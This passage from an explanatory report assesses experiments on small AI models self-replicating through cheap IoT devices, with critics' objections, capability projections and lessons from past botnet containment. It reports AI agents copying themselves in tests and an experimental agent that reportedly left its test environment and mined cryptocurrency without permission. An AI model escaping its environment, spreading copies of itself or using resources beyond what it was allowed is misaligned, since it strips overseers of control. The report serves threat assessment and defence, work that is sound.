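Neither main experiment demonstrated a self-sustaining network. The small model ran on real TV boxes but did not spread from them. GLM-5.2 spread, but on simulated devices, and it is larger than the models meant for such cheap hardware. Slashdot's *Anthropic Warns Small AI Models Could Self-Replicate Through IoT Devices* (2026) quotes an Ars Technica report that treated the finding with caution because the work also revealed "significant challenges".

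Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, was harsher, calling the experiment "engineered to succeed" and arguing that it still did not support its headline. Kurtzer pointed out that the researchers' own software started the agents, the researchers told the agents to spread, and the target machines required no login.

The missing login is the most serious of these criticisms because breaking in is a large part of what a worm does. But it matters less for cheap household devices than for a bank. Stanciuc notes that Kimwolf, an ordinary botnet, infected more than two million devices, mostly off-brand Android TV boxes. If simple malware can get into such devices, breaking in may not be the hardest step for a small AI model. The model would still have to combine that step with all the others, which Anthropic's test did not require.

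Ciaran Martin saw "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration" in the post. His criticism is fair when applied to anyone who treats the experiments as proof of Amodei's warning, but less fair to Zhou and Freeman, who state that a replicator might be slow and that small models still fail at the full task. The experiments fit Jessica Ji's view, reported by Geo News, that the likelihood is unknown but not zero. They can't be used to estimate a percentage, because they did not test the worm against real owners, internet providers or police.

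### The projection for the end of 2026

Based on how quickly small, freely available models had improved, Zhou and Freeman projected that small models would match GLM-5.2 on their simplified tests by the end of 2026. They also wrote that replicators based on small models might be possible "soon after". Even if small models match GLM-5.2 by then, it will not mean that such a worm can survive on the internet.

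Palisade's results give some support to the trend. In the same tests, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 succeeded in 33% of attempts, while an older Qwen model with 122 billion parameters succeeded in 6–19%, according to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. The comparison is imperfect because the larger model uses only about 10 billion of its parameters at a time.

Palisade's small model also seems to have done in May what Anthropic's small models could not do in October, probably because the tests differed. Palisade's model ran on a data-centre chip, while Anthropic's had to work within the limits of cheap devices. Neither group has shown that a small model can both get past real defences and work within those limits.

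Several things could break the trend. Small models may reach a limit on how much skill fits into 30 billion parameters. They may keep improving at separate tasks without becoming reliable enough to complete a long series of them. Developers could also remove hacking knowledge from the training data for open-weight models, although the trend could continue if even one developer didn't.

Progress could also be faster than expected. In November, METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic had been advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate since October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). This is only indirect evidence about small open-weight models. They often improve after the largest models do, partly because developers can train them on a stronger model's answers, but METR did not measure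 how quickly the gains would reach these smaller models.

Whether the trend continues matters more than the exact date. Zhou and Freeman were looking about two and a half months ahead. If small models improved at only half the expected rate, they would get there in five months, by mid-March 2027, which is still well within the near term.

### Released on purpose or acting alone

Palisade distinguishes a worm that people release from an agent that starts replicating on its own. A person who releases a worm can meet several of the conditions for replication by choosing the model, supplying the first machines and telling the worm to spread. Kurtzer's complaint that Anthropic instructed its agents to replicate doesn't apply to a released worm, because a criminal would give the same instruction. Palisade expects that even people with few resources may soon be able to release such worms.

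An agent acting alone would need a reason to spread, and some evidence suggests that one could arise without anyone asking for it. Palisade notes that frontier agents have tried to copy themselves in controlled tests. According to Live Science, researchers linked with the Chinese company Alibaba reported in December 2025 that an experimental agent had left its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission. Mining can bring in money, but an agent that does it once is still far from supporting itself. The July agents at OpenAI had the skill to keep a fleet running inside Hugging Face, but they were trying to pass a test and showed no sign of wanting to keep running after it ended.

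In the next year or so, a lasting network therefore seems more likely to begin with a deliberate release than with an escape. The person responsible might soon lose control of it. Investigators would then face the same problem as with an escaped agent, except that its creator might be able to tell them how it worked.

### Could a small model do great harm?

The small size that lets a model spread also limits what it can do. In AISI's July tests, GLM-5.2 stalled about a third of the way through an attack on a small, undefended company network. A small model that only matched GLM-5.2 at replication would probably do no better at such an attack, and it would be far slower. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per run, which a model on Anthropic's TV boxes would need more than six years to write, though much of such a budget goes to reading, which is faster.

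A large number of devices would provide less computing power than it might seem. Stanciuc reports that a network as big as Kimwolf would have only about as much as 40 Nvidia H100 chips. At an assumed $3 an hour per chip, renting the same power would cost less than $3,000 a day, so criminals who mainly want computing power have easier ways to get it.

Household devices are also unreliable. If a model needs 15 devices running together, and each is on and connected 98% of the time, all 15 will be available only about 74% of the time. A worm could keep spare copies of each part of the model, but then it would need more devices for the same amount of work.

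But a botnet doesn't have to be intelligent to do damage. In October 2016, attackers used Mirai to flood Dyn, a company that helped direct internet traffic, and many people could not reach services such as Twitter and Netflix for hours. The infected cameras and recorders only had to send junk traffic. A network of small agents could cause a similarly major failure at a supplier without any copy being a skilled hacker. The models would mainly find new devices and replace lost ones.

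A network of agent copies running on small models would still fall far short of a highly autonomous cyber-capable agent, which can keep attacking well-defended networks for weeks. But if the copies could switch to better small models as developers released them, a network that began as a nuisance might become much more capable without spreading any further.

### How people contained earlier worms and botnets

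People have contained past malware outbreaks by patching the flaws the malware used, disrupting its communications, arresting its operators or exploiting mistakes in its design. Some of these methods would be less reliable against agents.

| Case | Scale | How people contained it | Would this work against an AI worm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Morris worm, 1988** | Several thousand computers | Researchers took it apart and shared fixes within days | Partly, but agents could look for other flaws |
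| **GameOver Zeus, 2014** | 500,000 to 1 million computers | Police and security companies took over the links between infected machines | Only if the copies need to communicate |
| **Mirai, 2016** | Over 600,000 devices at its peak | Restarting a device removed the malware, and police caught the creators | Restarting might help, but there may be nobody to arrest |
| **WannaCry, 2017** | Over 200,000 computers in about 150 countries | Hutchins registered a web address that made new copies stop | Only if the worm had a similar weakness |

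Zhengxiong Li worries about the lack of a central off switch, as do Zhou and Freeman, but the GameOver Zeus botnet suggests that this obstacle can be overcome. Its infected computers passed instructions to each other instead of relying on a single server, and the authorities still disrupted the network by redirecting those communications. An AI worm would be harder to stop this way if each copy could decide what to do next, though any model split across several devices would need constant communication between them to run.

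Defenders have usually contained malware without removing every copy. Restarting a device cleared Mirai from its memory, but another infected machine could reinfect it if the owner kept the default password. Mirai's creators also published its code, and other criminals used it to build new botnets. WannaCry still attempts to spread nine years after its release. Malware can therefore last for years without doing much harm. The third outcome on the scale is worse and requires a network that keeps adapting as defenders remove parts of it.

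An AI worm would have weaknesses. Even a small language model takes up gigabytes, far more than Mirai's tiny program, so internet providers could look for large files moving between devices that don't normally communicate, and they could quarantine infected customers, as Stanciuc reports. The worm might instead download its model from a public website, but the website's operator could notice the requests and block them. Copies of the same model would also tend to make the same mistakes, so a decoy device that fooled one might fool many others.

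An AI worm's slower spread would also help defenders. Mirai took over more than 65,000 devices on its first day, whereas Anthropic expects an AI worm on cheap hardware to double in size every few days. If it started from 15 boxes and doubled every three days, it would need about seven weeks to become as large as Kimwolf. That is enough time for defenders to respond if somebody notices the worm early, but a slow worm on devices that nobody watches may attract little attention at first.

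Defenders could shrink the network without finding every copy at once, as long as copies disappear faster than new ones replace them. If a copy survives for 12 days and produces a new one every three, it leaves four successors on average. If defenders cut its survival to two days, it leaves fewer than one, and the network dies out. That reduction would depend on the internet providers and device makers that have let millions of insecure TV boxes stay online.

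According to 凤凰网, Anthropic's researchers think slow replicators would be a warning that faster ones, able to break into better-protected machines, might follow. They advise the industry to prevent replicators where it can and to prepare for some to persist. Securing cheap devices and arranging in advance for providers to disconnect infected ones would help with both, and would also work against ordinary botnets.
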